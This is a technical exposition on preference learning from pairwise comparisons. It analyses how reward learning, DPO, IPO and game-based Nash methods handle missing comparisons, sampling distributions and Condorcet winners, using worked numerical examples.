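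A learner can't add decoys to a fixed dataset. When Audiffren and Ralaivola tried their algorithm on film ratings from MovieLens, they could therefore look only for an approximate front, with ε = 0.05. They kept the 159 films with at least 50,000 ratings and simulated each duel by picking a random user who had rated both films. The front contained *Pulp Fiction*, *Fight Club*, *The Shawshank Redemption*, *The Godfather* and the fifth *Star Wars* episode. The five films with the highest average ratings included *The Godfather: Part II*, but the front had a film from a different genre instead. The result is suggestive, but there was no known correct answer to check it against, and the algorithm couldn't have distinguished five equally popular films from five incomparable ones.

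### When nobody compared the pair

Filling a missing entry with 1/2, as if the pair were incomparable, could hide a strong preference, so the entry should remain unknown.

*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) models the options as nodes of a graph, with an edge joining each pair that somebody compared. In the worst-case version, an adversary who knows which pairs are missing chooses the preference matrix. The same worst-case approach is useful for choosing a policy.

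Suppose that 70% of judges prefer a to b, and nobody has compared c with anything:

| | against a | against b | against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0.7 | ? |
| b | 0.3 | 1/2 | ? |
| c | ? | ? | 1/2 |

The undominated options are a and c. Bradley-Terry can't rank them because no chain of comparisons links c to the other options, so c's reward could take any value.

Let x, y and z be the probabilities that the policy gives to a, b and c, and let the missing entries take whatever values are worst for it. Its lowest possible win rates are:

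- against a: 0.5x + 0.3y
- against b: 0.7x + 0.5y
- against c: 0.5z

Always playing a guarantees nothing, because every judge might prefer c. Always playing c also guarantees nothing, because every judge might prefer a. Moving probability from b to a helps against both a and b, so the best policy has y = 0 and makes 0.5x equal to 0.5z. It plays a and c half the time each and wins at least 25% of the time against any opponent. It wins only 25% if c always beats a and the opponent always plays c, because it then loses whenever it draws a and wins half the time when it draws c.

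*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm built on the same principle. The algorithm collects every preference function in a chosen class that fits the dataset closely enough, then picks the policy with the best worst case over those functions and the opponents. In this example, it returns the half-and-half policy if the class contains every possible matrix and the penalty for moving away from πref is negligible.

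The hedge gets much weaker as the number of options grows. If no two of m options have been compared, the best policy chooses among them uniformly at random and guarantees a win rate of only 1/(2m). For a thousand uncompared responses, that is 0.05%, and nearly all of the policy's outputs would be answers that nobody has checked.

Assumptions about the judges can shrink the unknown range. Suppose the developer also learns that 60% of judges prefer b to c. The entry for a against c is still missing, but its possible values depend on what the developer is willing to assume:

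| Assumption | Probability that a beats c |
|---|---|
| None | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| The majority preferences form a ranking | Above 0.5 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 0.7 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.78 |

Strong stochastic transitivity means that when i ranks above j and j above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (2026) surveys methods that fill the gaps in a comparison matrix or compute weights from the existing entries. These methods are only as reliable as the assumption that links the missing entries to the others.

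Under any of the last three assumptions, a is the Condorcet winner and the policy should always play it. Without any of them, the best hedge plays a 37.5% of the time and b 62.5%, which guarantees a win rate of 37.5%. Option b gets the larger share even though a beats it, because b is the only option that has been compared with c. A developer who removes every dominated option before hedging would therefore get a worse guarantee.

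### Staying close to what the data cover

Research on learning from fixed datasets usually recommends avoiding c instead. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) compare two actions, one of which has a slightly higher estimated reward but much more uncertainty. They argue that the better-known action is the sensible choice, but RLHF and DPO favor the other because its estimate is higher. The remedy, pessimism, is to give each option a low estimate of its reward that is still consistent with the data. An option with no data gets the lowest estimate, so the policy plays a rather than c.

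This rule and the half-and-half hedge both prepare for the worst case, but they define a loss differently. If each option has its own reward, the value of playing a doesn't depend on c, so leaving c out is safe. In the comparison game, an opponent might play c, and the policy could lose to it.

#### What coverage buys

Coverage measures how often the dataset contains the options that a given policy would choose. For a single prompt, the coefficient for a policy π is

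C(π) = Σ_i π(i)²/µ(i),

where µ is again the sampling distribution. Suppose µ gives 49.5% each to a and b and 1% to c. Then C is about 2 for the policy that always plays a, 25.5 for the half-and-half hedge and 100 for the policy that always plays c. If c never appears, it is infinite for any policy that plays c at all.

Barla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee. With single-policy coverage, the trained policy comes close to any policy with a small C. With all-policy coverage, the bound depends on the largest C of any policy, so one rare response can make the bound useless even when the data cover the best response well. They describe DPO's guarantees as all-policy.

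Their method, PEPO, needs only single-policy coverage. It splits the dataset into several parts and trains a separate DPO-style model on each, with a modified Bradley-Terry loss that allows ties. The final policy gives each response the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, reduces that probability further if the response is uncertain, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if two models give (a, b, c) probabilities of (0.60, 0.10, 0.30) and (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), the minimums are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05. Ignoring the extra reduction, the final policy is about (0.80, 0.13, 0.07). Response a gains at the expense of b and c because both models give it the same probability.

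The theorem assumes that Bradley-Terry holds and that there are finitely many prompts and responses. Its bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of responses, so it is useless for a language model. The theory uses a larger reduction for responses with fewer comparisons, but in their experiments Barla and colleagues use a constant reduction, which cancels in the rescaling. For a response that appears in none of the parts, the only protection is disagreement between the models, and models that start from the same πref may not disagree about a response none of them has seen.

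#### The reference policy and the data can disagree

Staying near the reference policy πref is the same as staying near well-covered options only if the compared responses came from πref. Developers often train a small model on comparisons between responses from larger ones, so µ, the distribution the compared responses came from, can be far from πref.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) shows that the usual KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting and replaces it with one based on the χ² divergence. The textbook χ² divergence of π from µ equals C(π) − 1, so it measures coverage directly. If a policy always plays an option with a 1% share of µ, its χ² divergence is 99 and its KL divergence is 4.6. If the share is 0.01%, the χ² divergence is 9,999 and the KL divergence is 9.2.

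Their method, χPO, measures distance from πref, so it relies on πref resembling µ. Barla and colleagues tested this with three actions. When the data came from πref, both χPO and PEPO did better than DPO. When πref put most of its probability on a bad action and the data mostly covered the best action, PEPO still worked, but χPO failed because it treated the best action as uncertain.

#### Coverage in the comparison game

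Single-policy coverage isn't enough to find a maximal lottery, as *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves for games in general. For example, if the equilibrium is always to play a, a dataset that covers only the equilibrium contains only comparisons of a with itself. The outcomes of those comparisons are random, and would be even if b beat a every time. The data have to cover the equilibrium policy against every rival that might beat it.

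Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on this kind of coverage, but argue that language models probably lack such coverage in practice. They cite RLHF training in which the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model averaged more than e^25, or about 70 billion. They also measured a KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's Gemma models, treating one as the source of the data and the other as the model to train on it.

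#### When to hedge and when to stay close

Hedging is easiest to justify when there are few options and someone has already vetted them. Suppose a company has three versions of a help page, and nobody compared the third because it arrived late. The third is probably about as good as the others, but if the company always shows version a, that version could lose to the third by a wide margin.

The case for staying close to πref is strongest when most unseen options are bad and πref reflects this. For example, almost every string a language model could write is nonsense, and πref gives nonsense very little probability. Missing comparisons can also be evidence against an option, as when labellers skipped c because it was obviously poor. And if a bad answer does far more harm than settling for a good answer when a better one exists, guaranteeing a win rate is the wrong goal.

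Ye and colleagues connect the two approaches by applying the KL penalty to both players in the game. Suppose πref gives 49.5% each to a and b and 1% to c, and the policy always plays a. With τ = 0.2, the penalty is 0.92 for an opponent that always plays c and 0.14 for one that always plays a. Switching completely from a to c adds 0.78 to the opponent's penalty but raises its win rate by at most 0.5, so the switch leaves it worse off. At τ = 0.05 the switch adds only about 0.2, so it can benefit the opponent if c beats a often enough, and the policy has to account for c again. The developer's choice of τ therefore partly reflects how much they trust πref about options that nobody has compared.

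### Which comparisons would settle the target

In the original example, the developer should first ask judges whether they prefer a or c. If a wins, it is the Condorcet winner and the preference between b and c doesn't matter. If c wins, the developer also has to ask them to compare b with c. If c beats b, c is the Condorcet winner. If b beats c, the three options form a cycle and the target depends on the sizes of all three margins.

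The developer needs more labels when preferences are more evenly split. For the majority of a sample to match the true majority 95% of the time, the developer needs about 65 labels if the true split is 60 to 40, about 270 if it is 55 to 45 and almost 7,000 if it is 51 to 49.

With many options, choosing the pairs well can save a lot of labels. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that knows a Condorcet winner exists and can choose each pair in turn. One way to identify the winner is to show that it beats every other option. If Δ_i is now its margin over option i, this takes roughly

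log(1/δ) · Σ 1/Δ_i²

comparisons, where δ is the acceptable chance of error. If the winner is only slightly better than its rivals, the sum is enormous.

The learner can instead rule out every option but one by showing that each of the others loses to something. For each option it rules out, it has to find an opponent that clearly beats that option and then confirm the win. If s of the K options beat option i by a margin of at least g, finding one of them takes roughly K/(s · g²) comparisons, and confirming the win takes log(1/δ)/g².

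Suppose there are 101 options and the Condorcet winner beats each of the others 52% of the time, a margin of 0.02. Each of the other 100 also loses to ten opponents by a margin of 0.3. With δ = 0.05, the direct method takes about 750,000 comparisons and the elimination method about 15,000. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors. Saad and colleagues give an algorithm that needs close to the smaller number of comparisons without knowing the margins in advance, and they prove nearly matching lower bounds. When the Condorcet winner is also the strongest opponent of every other option, as it is under strong stochastic transitivity, elimination has no advantage over the direct method.

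In their simulations with 64 options, the algorithm used fewer comparisons than MidSearch, an earlier method. A third method, Explore-Verify, was sometimes competitive at that size, but its comparison count grew much faster as the number of options rose to 900. All three methods used hand-set constants, so the growth rates are more informative than the absolute counts.

The elimination method is reliable only if a Condorcet winner exists. In a three-way cycle, a learner can correctly find that a beats b and b beats c, then declare a the winner even though c beats a. If cycles are possible, the learner has to test the last candidate directly against every other option, which brings back the large sum whenever that candidate's margins are small.

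A language model may also almost never generate the response worth comparing. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study training in which the model keeps generating new responses for judges to compare. They construct a case where a policy trained on its own samples stays a fixed distance from the equilibrium unless the number of comparisons grows exponentially in 1/τ. When τ is small, the policy could gain a great deal from a rare response but must sample it first. Their method therefore takes some of the compared responses from a second policy, trained to find opponents that expose poorly covered parts of the matrix.

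## What reward learning, DPO and IPO converge to

Choosing a target only helps if the training loss leads to it. In the simplest case to analyse, the developer has unlimited labels, the optimiser finds the exact minimum, and the policy can give any probability to any option. Each comparison pairs two options drawn independently from the sampling distribution µ, which gives every option some chance of appearing. Even under these generous conditions, reward learning, DPO and IPO all favour options with high Borda scores, so they can rank another option above the Condorcet winner.

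Independent draws sometimes pair an option with itself, and the Borda scores in this section count each such pair as half a win. Under a uniform µ, this moves every score closer to 1/2 without changing the order. The worked examples use invented matrices.

### The Borda theorem

An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit gives each option its own reward and chooses the rewards that minimise

L(r) = − Σ_i Σ_j µ(i) · µ(j) · P_ij · log σ(r(i) − r(j)).

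Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted rewards follow the order of the Borda scores. The slope of the loss with respect to r(i) is

µ(i) · Σ_j µ(j) · [σ(r(i) − r(j)) − P_ij].

At a finite minimum every slope is zero. Since µ(i) is positive, this means that

B(i) = Σ_j µ(j) · σ(r(i) − r(j)).

The left side is the option's Borda score, and the right side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for it. Let f(t) = Σ_j µ(j) · σ(t − r(j)). Each term increases with t, so f is strictly increasing, and the equation above becomes B(i) = f(r(i)) for every option i. An option with a higher Borda score therefore gets a higher reward.

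Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for B(i) to Ernst Zermelo, and then to Bradley and Terry, who found it independently. All three assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true, but the proof does not use that assumption.

If c beats both a and b with probability 0.55 and a beats b with probability 0.95, the fitted rewards under a uniform µ are about 1.33 for a, 0.89 for c and 0 for b.

| Pair | Share of judges | Fitted probability |
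|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| c over b | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| a over c | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Each entry is off by about 0.16, but the errors cancel in each option's total. For example, a's two win rates sum to 1.40 in both columns. The model gets each option's average win rate right but reverses the preference between a and c. More labels won't help, because this is already the fit to the exact matrix.

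### Reward learning and DPO share an optimum

Once the rewards are fitted, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π(i) ∝ πref(i) · exp(r(i)/τ),

where ∝ means that the right side still has to be rescaled to sum to 1. To see why, call this policy π\* and substitute it into the objective, which becomes a constant minus τ · KL(π ‖ π\*). The penalty is zero only when π = π\*.

With a uniform πref and τ = 1, the example policy plays a 52% of the time, c 34% and b 14%. With other reference policies, the ratio π/πref follows the Borda order, but π itself may not. For example, if πref plays c 80% of the time and a and b 10% each, training raises a to 16% and leaves c at about 80%. The final policy mostly plays c, the Condorcet winner, only because πref already did.

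DPO converges to the same policy as reward learning. Any policy π corresponds to the rewards r(i) = τ · log(π(i)/πref(i)), and any finite rewards correspond to a policy through the formula above. The DPO loss of the policy equals the Bradley-Terry loss of its rewards. So if finite rewards minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, the matching policy minimises the DPO loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved this for any preference matrix whose loss has a finite minimiser, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds. DPO therefore follows the Borda order too.

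The DPO loss has no separate penalty term, so τ only sets the scale for converting between rewards and log-probabilities. At τ = 1 with a uniform πref, a policy choosing between two options therefore picks each one as often as the judges do. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this preference matching in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, and prove that a policy can match every pair in this way only if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

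Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives when πref leans strongly against the judges. Suppose 75% of judges prefer a to b, but πref plays a only 10% of the time. At τ = 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a by 3, from 1/9 to 1/3, so the policy plays a 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues are right that this policy still favours the option most judges rejected, and reversing that requires τ below 1/2. But regularised reward learning has the same optimum, and the equivalence proof doesn't require the optimal policy to favour the judges' choice.

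They also argue that DPO's gradient becomes too weak for the policy to escape. But in their own formula the gradient depends on how far the policy has moved from πref, so its sigmoid factor is 1/2 at the start of training, however biased πref is. Reward learning and DPO do differ if reward learning is given the judges' true rewards and DPO is trained on unanimous labels. DPO would then widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses forever, but so would a reward model trained on those labels.

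### When there is no finite optimum

The Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimiser unless the options can be split into two groups, one of which sometimes beats the other and never loses to it.

If there is such a split, adding the same amount to every reward in the unbeaten group improves the fit on every comparison between the groups and changes nothing within them. The loss therefore keeps falling as that amount grows and never reaches a minimum. If there is no such split, then however the rewards spread apart, some option whose reward is falling sometimes beats one whose reward is rising. The loss on those comparisons grows without limit, which keeps the rewards from spreading apart indefinitely.

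The rewards can therefore stay finite when one option always beats another, provided a chain of occasional wins leads from the loser back to the winner. In the example, a could beat b every time and the rewards would stay finite, because b sometimes beats c and c sometimes beats a. If c beat both of the others every time, its reward would grow without limit, and the policy would approach "always c" at any τ. DPO also drives the probability of an option that never wins to zero. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) states that DPO always has a unique optimum. That is true if every entry lies strictly between 0 and 1, but it can fail when entries equal 0 or 1.

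In small datasets, options that never win are common. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons among 1,000 equally good options, choosing pairs at random. Each option wins once on average, so by the Poisson approximation about 37% never win. About 14% of the options never appear, and the other 23% appear but always lose. DPO would remove the options that always lose, even though they are as good as the rest.

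Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less vulnerable in practice because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps the rewards finite and the policy closer to πref than the exact optimum would be. DPO has no reward model and so lacks this accidental protection, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

### IPO's closed form

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues place these methods in a family that they call Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. The developer picks a non-decreasing function Ψ and maximises

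Σ_i Σ_j π(i) · µ(j) · Ψ(P_ij) − τ · KL(π ‖ πref).

This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with Σ_j µ(j) · Ψ(P_ij) as the reward of option i, so the solution has the same form too. IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which makes the reward equal to the Borda score:

π(i) ∝ πref(i) · exp(B(i)/τ).

IPO maximizes a policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, µ, with a penalty weighted by τ for moving away from πref. Its rewards are bounded between 0 and 1. If judges always prefer one of two options and µ and πref are uniform, the IPO policy chooses the preferred option 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1.

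In the 0.55 matrix, the Borda scores under a uniform µ are 0.633 for a, 0.533 for c and 0.333 for b. With a uniform πref, the odds of a against c are exp(0.1/τ), which exceeds 1 at every τ. These are the two optima:

| Method | τ | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1 | 37.8% | 34.2% | 28.0% |
| IPO | 0.1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| DPO | 1 | 52.5% | 33.7% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 98.8% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |

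Both methods rank a first. The developer can't compare them fairly at equal τ, because the reward gap between a and c is about 0.44 in the Bradley-Terry fit and only 0.1 in IPO. For a and c, DPO at a given τ therefore behaves like IPO at a τ about 4.4 times smaller. With either method, reducing τ puts more probability on a and doesn't correct the ranking.

The choice of Ψ determines how much a lopsided entry such as 0.95 counts:

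| Ψ(q) | a ranks above c when µ(b) is above |
|---|---|
| log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)) | 6.8% |
| identity (IPO) | 11.1% |
| 1 if q is above 1/2, 1/2 if equal, otherwise 0 | never |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the log-odds version coincides with RLHF and DPO when the Bradley-Terry model holds. That model doesn't hold here, and the actual DPO optimum follows the Borda order, so its threshold is 11.1%, the same as IPO's.

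Comparisons alone don't tell the developer which function to use. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) consider evaluations of a policy that use only the preference data. They require an evaluation to rise with the preference probability P_ij when both sides give fixed answers, and to weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. They prove that only averages of h(P_ij), for some increasing function h, meet both conditions. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is no penalty, every such h leads to the same best policy against every opponent. Otherwise the best policy generally depends on both h and the opponent.

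### How sampling decides the winner

In the 0.55 matrix, c has a higher Borda score than a only when b makes up less than 1/9 of µ, so IPO, DPO and reward learning raise c more than a only under that condition. If µ(b) is 5%, c's score is 0.0275 higher than a's. With a uniform πref, IPO then plays c 1.3 times as often as a at τ = 0.1 and nearly 16 times as often at τ = 0.01.

#### No sampling distribution works for every matrix

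Chen and colleagues prove that no µ makes IPO always put the Condorcet winner first. For any µ that covers every option, they construct a three-option preference matrix on which IPO fails to do so. When µ is uniform, the Condorcet winner in their matrix beats each rival 58% of the time, but one rival beats the other 92% of the time, which gives that rival a Borda score of 0.61 against the winner's 0.56.

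If c's margin over both rivals in the 0.55 matrix is m instead of 0.05, option a outranks c whenever m is below 0.45 · µ(b). So however rarely µ draws b, a small enough m produces the wrong order.

A Condorcet winner can never rank last. It scores above 1/2 under every µ, because it never has worse than even odds against any opponent. The µ-weighted average of all the scores is exactly 1/2, so some other option must score below 1/2. This agrees with another result from Chen and colleagues, that for some matrices with a clear ranking, changing µ can move the best option to any position except last.

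#### Choosing µ to suit the matrix

Chen and colleagues also prove that every matrix with a Condorcet winner has some µ that works. The developer can draw the winner almost every time. The winner then scores about 1/2, because it is mostly compared with itself, and each rival scores close to its win rate against the winner, which is below 1/2. If the winner's margin is at least 0.05 against every rival, drawing it more than 10/11 of the time is enough, whatever the other entries are.

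They prove a similar result for cycles, where some µ gives every member of the Smith set a higher score than every outsider. This µ is a mixture of the set's members that no member loses to on average, with a little probability spread over everything else. The minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists, as the equilibrium of a game in which both players try to lose. Members score at least 1/2 against the mixture, and outsiders score below 1/2 because they lose to every member.

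Both constructions assume that the developer already knows which response wins each pairing, but the comparisons were supposed to establish that. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating P first, for example with dueling bandits. They also argue that people and well-trained models already produce better responses more often than a uniform sampler would. This tendency helps but doesn't guarantee that a bad answer such as b falls below its threshold.

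Sometimes no µ recovers the whole ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that such matrices exist, and this is a simple one:

| | against a | against b | against c | against d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| d | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Majorities rank the options in the order a, b, c, d. But a scores higher than b only if a and b together make up more than two thirds of µ, and c scores higher than d only if c and d together make up more than two thirds. These conditions can't both hold, so the scores can't match the majority ranking.

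#### When sampling doesn't matter

The problem disappears under strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if i ranks above j, i wins at least as often as j against every opponent. Any weighted average of the win rates then preserves the ranking, so IPO ranks the options correctly for every µ. The 0.55 matrix violates this condition. Since c beats a and a beats b 95% of the time, c should beat b at least 95% of the time, but it does so only 55% of the time.

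Sampling can still change the strength of IPO's preferences. One example is the Bradley-Terry matrix where a beats b and b beats c with probability 2/3 and a beats c with probability 4/5, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform πref. IPO plays a about 5.1 times as often as b if µ draws a 80% of the time and the others 10% each, and 4.1 times as often if µ draws c 80% of the time instead. Chen and colleagues prove that shifting µ towards highly ranked options widens the gap between two options if their win rates meet an extra condition.

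DPO's optimum doesn't depend on µ in this example. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens only when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. When µ concentrates on one pair, the fitted rewards must reproduce the entry for that pair, so rewards that are optimal for every µ must reproduce all the entries.

#### Near-duplicates

IPO inherits the Borda rule's sensitivity to copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find.

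Suppose the options in the 0.55 matrix include two wordings of c, and µ and πref are uniform over the four texts. At τ = 0.1, IPO plays a 46% of the time and the two wordings of c 49% in total, compared with 71% for a and 26% for c when c has one wording. Part of the change comes from the Borda scores, because the extra copy of c cuts a's lead over c from 0.1 to 0.0625. The rest comes from πref, which now gives c two shares instead of one.

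If the two wordings instead split c's original shares of µ and πref between them, the totals stay at 26% and 71%. So wording doesn't affect the closed form as long as µ and πref measure how often the model gives each answer, however phrased. Wording does affect it when someone filters, deduplicates or resamples the candidates. Halpern and colleagues describe work that extends independence of clones to responses that are merely similar.

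### What binary labels change

Many developers replace several annotators' labels with the majority verdict before training. This turns preference-matrix entries above 1/2 into 1 and entries below 1/2 into 0. The Borda theorem still applies to the resulting matrix, where an option's score under a uniform µ depends only on its number of wins. Reward learning therefore ranks options by the Copeland rule, as Xiao and colleagues prove.

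In the 0.55 matrix, c has two wins, a has one and b has none. At τ = 0.1, IPO plays c 96% of the time with majority labels, but plays a 71% of the time with the original labels. With majority labels, reward learning and DPO have no finite optimum because c never loses. Their policies approach "always c" at every τ, and their rewards tend toward the Copeland order.

With majority labels, a Condorcet winner c also comes first whatever µ is. It beats every other option and ties with itself, so its score is 1 − µ(c)/2. Any other option j loses to c and ties with itself, so its score is lower, at most 1 − µ(c) − µ(j)/2. Chen and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply, because the labels no longer contain the margins that let a overtake c.

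Xiao and colleagues use the same idea to explain why RLHF works well despite the Borda rule's faults. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of responses, since a second labeller would double the cost, so every observed entry is 0 or 1. Reward learning then ranks the Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one, and recovers the complete ranking if the labels form one.

That guarantee concerns the labels, which can differ from the population's preferences. With one label for each pair in the 0.55 matrix, the possible outcomes are:

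| Outcome of the three labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| a wins both its comparisons | 43% |
| c wins both its comparisons | 30% |
| a cycle | 25% |
| b wins both its comparisons | 2% |

The most likely apparent Condorcet winner is a, not c. When the comparisons form a cycle, reward learning gives all three options equal rewards and the policy stays at πref, even though two are clearly better than the third.

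Pooling single labels also removes their effect. If 100 people each label the same pair once and the developer trains on every label separately, the loss depends on the average label, so P and the Borda rule apply again. A reward model that treats similar prompts alike probably does some of this averaging too. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency that comes from single labels "largely incidental" and recommend an explicit majority vote when several people label each pair.

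### Least squares on the comparison graph

The closed forms assume that µ can produce every pair. Real datasets lack some pairs, so it matters how the losses behave on the pairs that are present.

Write h(i) for log(π(i)/πref(i)). Each label in sampled IPO pulls the winner's h towards a value 1/(2τ) above the loser's. If n_ij labels compare i with j and a share p_ij of them favour i, the pulls average out, and up to a constant the whole loss is

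Σ n_ij · [h(i) − h(j) − (p_ij − 1/2)/τ]²,

with one term for each compared pair. This is a weighted least-squares problem on a graph whose nodes are the options and whose edges are the compared pairs. IPO looks for heights h whose differences match the observed margins as closely as possible.

If the two options in each comparison are drawn independently from µ, then n_ij is proportional to µ(i) · µ(j), and the best heights are B(i)/τ plus a constant, which is the closed form again. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof depends on this independence, so other ways of choosing pairs lead to other policies.

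Suppose a developer compares a with b and b with c in the 0.55 matrix, but never a with c. The graph is a chain, so the heights can match both margins exactly. Option a ends up 0.45/τ above b and c ends up 0.05/τ above b, so a is 0.40/τ above c. For IPO, this implies that 90% of judges prefer a to c. DPO adds log-odds instead of margins, which implies 94%. The true figure is 45%, and more labels on the two existing pairs would not correct the error.

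#### Options that nothing connects

Chen and colleagues show that the least-squares problem has a unique solution when the graph is connected. Otherwise the problem doesn't determine how high one connected group should stand relative to another, so m separate groups leave m − 1 relative weights free. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three options in which µ never draws the third. Infinitely many policies then minimise the loss, because it depends only on the ratio of the first two options' probabilities.

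Where training ends depends on where it started. Suppose 70% of judges prefer a to b and nobody has compared c with anything. Take a policy with one logit (a raw score that the softmax function turns into probabilities) for each option, trained by gradient descent from a uniform πref. The loss depends only on the difference between the logits of a and b. Each step moves those two by equal amounts in opposite directions and leaves c's logit alone. IPO then finishes at:

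| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| 0.1 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | about 0.005% |

The probability of c falls from a third to almost nothing as τ shrinks, even though no judge has seen c. This happens because c's logit stays fixed while a's rises, and the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1. At τ = 0.1, c finishes at 24.5%, but it would finish at 39% if the initial policy and πref both made c twice as likely as each of the others.

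The KL penalty in the ΨPO objective covers every option, but in the sampled losses of IPO and DPO, πref appears only in the differences for compared pairs, so it does not constrain c during training. It influences c only because developers normally start training from πref. If they start from another model, c's weight comes from that model.

Connecting all the options takes many comparisons. If 1,000 options are compared in random pairs, about 135 are still isolated after 1,000 comparisons, and the expected number is about one even after 3,500. Many datasets for language models contain only two responses to each prompt, so each prompt's graph has a single edge and every other response is disconnected from it. The loss does not directly determine the probabilities of those other responses, which depend on the starting model and on how training on other comparisons changes the network's shared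 parameters.

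## What methods that treat comparisons as a game converge to

IPO's ranking depends on its fixed opponent µ. Game-based methods instead score each option by its win rate against the policy being trained, so a bad option stops affecting the ranking as the policy stops choosing it.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this idea to language models. The training target is the equilibrium of the comparison game between two policies. Both players pay the usual penalty for moving away from πref, so the first player's payoff is

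P(π, π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ πref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ πref).

The second player gets 1 minus this amount.

Training needs an entry of P for every pair of responses the current policy produces, and a fixed dataset won't contain them all. Developers can ask a judge about each new pair or fit a preference model, a network that reads two responses and estimates the probability that a judge prefers the first. With unlimited data, a flexible enough preference model recovers every entry the data cover, even if µ draws some pairs much more often than others, and it can represent a cycle. It has to extrapolate to pairs outside the data, and the policy then approaches the equilibrium of the network's matrix rather than the judges' matrix.

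### The regularised equilibrium

Suppose the opponent's policy π′ stays fixed, and write (Pπ′)(i) for option i's win rate against it. The first player's problem then has the same form as the RLHF objective, with this win rate as the reward, so the best reply is

π(i) ∝ πref(i) · exp((Pπ′)(i)/τ).

Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Swapping the two players' policies gives an equilibrium too, because the game is symmetric, so both players must use the same policy. That policy is the best reply to itself:

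π(i) ∝ πref(i) · exp((Pπ)(i)/τ).

This is IPO's closed form with µ replaced by π. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that drawing the compared pairs from the current policy is enough to make this replacement. The gradient of this "online IPO" is zero only at the regularised equilibrium.

Unlike online IPO, online DPO does not generally converge to the regularised equilibrium. With two options, that equilibrium is a fixed point of online DPO only if judges split evenly. If 80% of judges prefer option a, πref is uniform and τ = 1, online IPO converges to choosing a 57% of the time, while online DPO converges to choosing it 80% of the time.

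#### The Condorcet winner and the 0.18 threshold

In the 0.55 matrix, c beats both a and b with probability 0.55, and a beats b with probability 0.95. Against the current policy π, the win rate of c exceeds that of a by

0.05 − 0.45 · π(b).

With a uniform πref, c therefore leads only if the policy plays b less than 1/9 of the time. The same threshold applied to µ(b) under IPO, but here τ determines whether the policy meets it. When c and a tie, each has probability 4/9 and b has 1/9. At that point a's win rate exceeds b's by 0.45 · (4/9 + 1/9) = 0.25, and a is four times as likely as b, so the fixed point requires 0.25/τ = ln 4, or τ ≈ 0.18. Below that value c leads, and above it a leads.

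| τ | Equilibrium: a | c | b | IPO, uniform µ: a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.4% | 34.7% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 34.2% | 28.0% |
| 0.1 | 41.1% | 53.8% | 5.1% | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 29.6% | 68.6% | 1.8% | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At τ = 1 the two methods are nearly the same, because the policy stays close to uniform and so resembles µ. Reducing τ makes IPO more confident in a but moves the equilibrium towards c. Online DPO also switches from a to c as τ falls, with the two tied at τ = ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.79. This fits the earlier calculation that DPO behaves like IPO at a τ about 4.4 times smaller.

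The threshold falls towards zero as c's margin over its rivals shrinks, so no positive τ puts the Condorcet winner first for every matrix. If c beat both rivals with probability 0.51, for example, it would come first only when τ is below about 0.074.

#### What remains of the guarantees

The equilibrium's guarantees about Condorcet winners and the Smith set hold exactly only without the penalty, because with any positive τ, every option that πref can produce keeps some probability.

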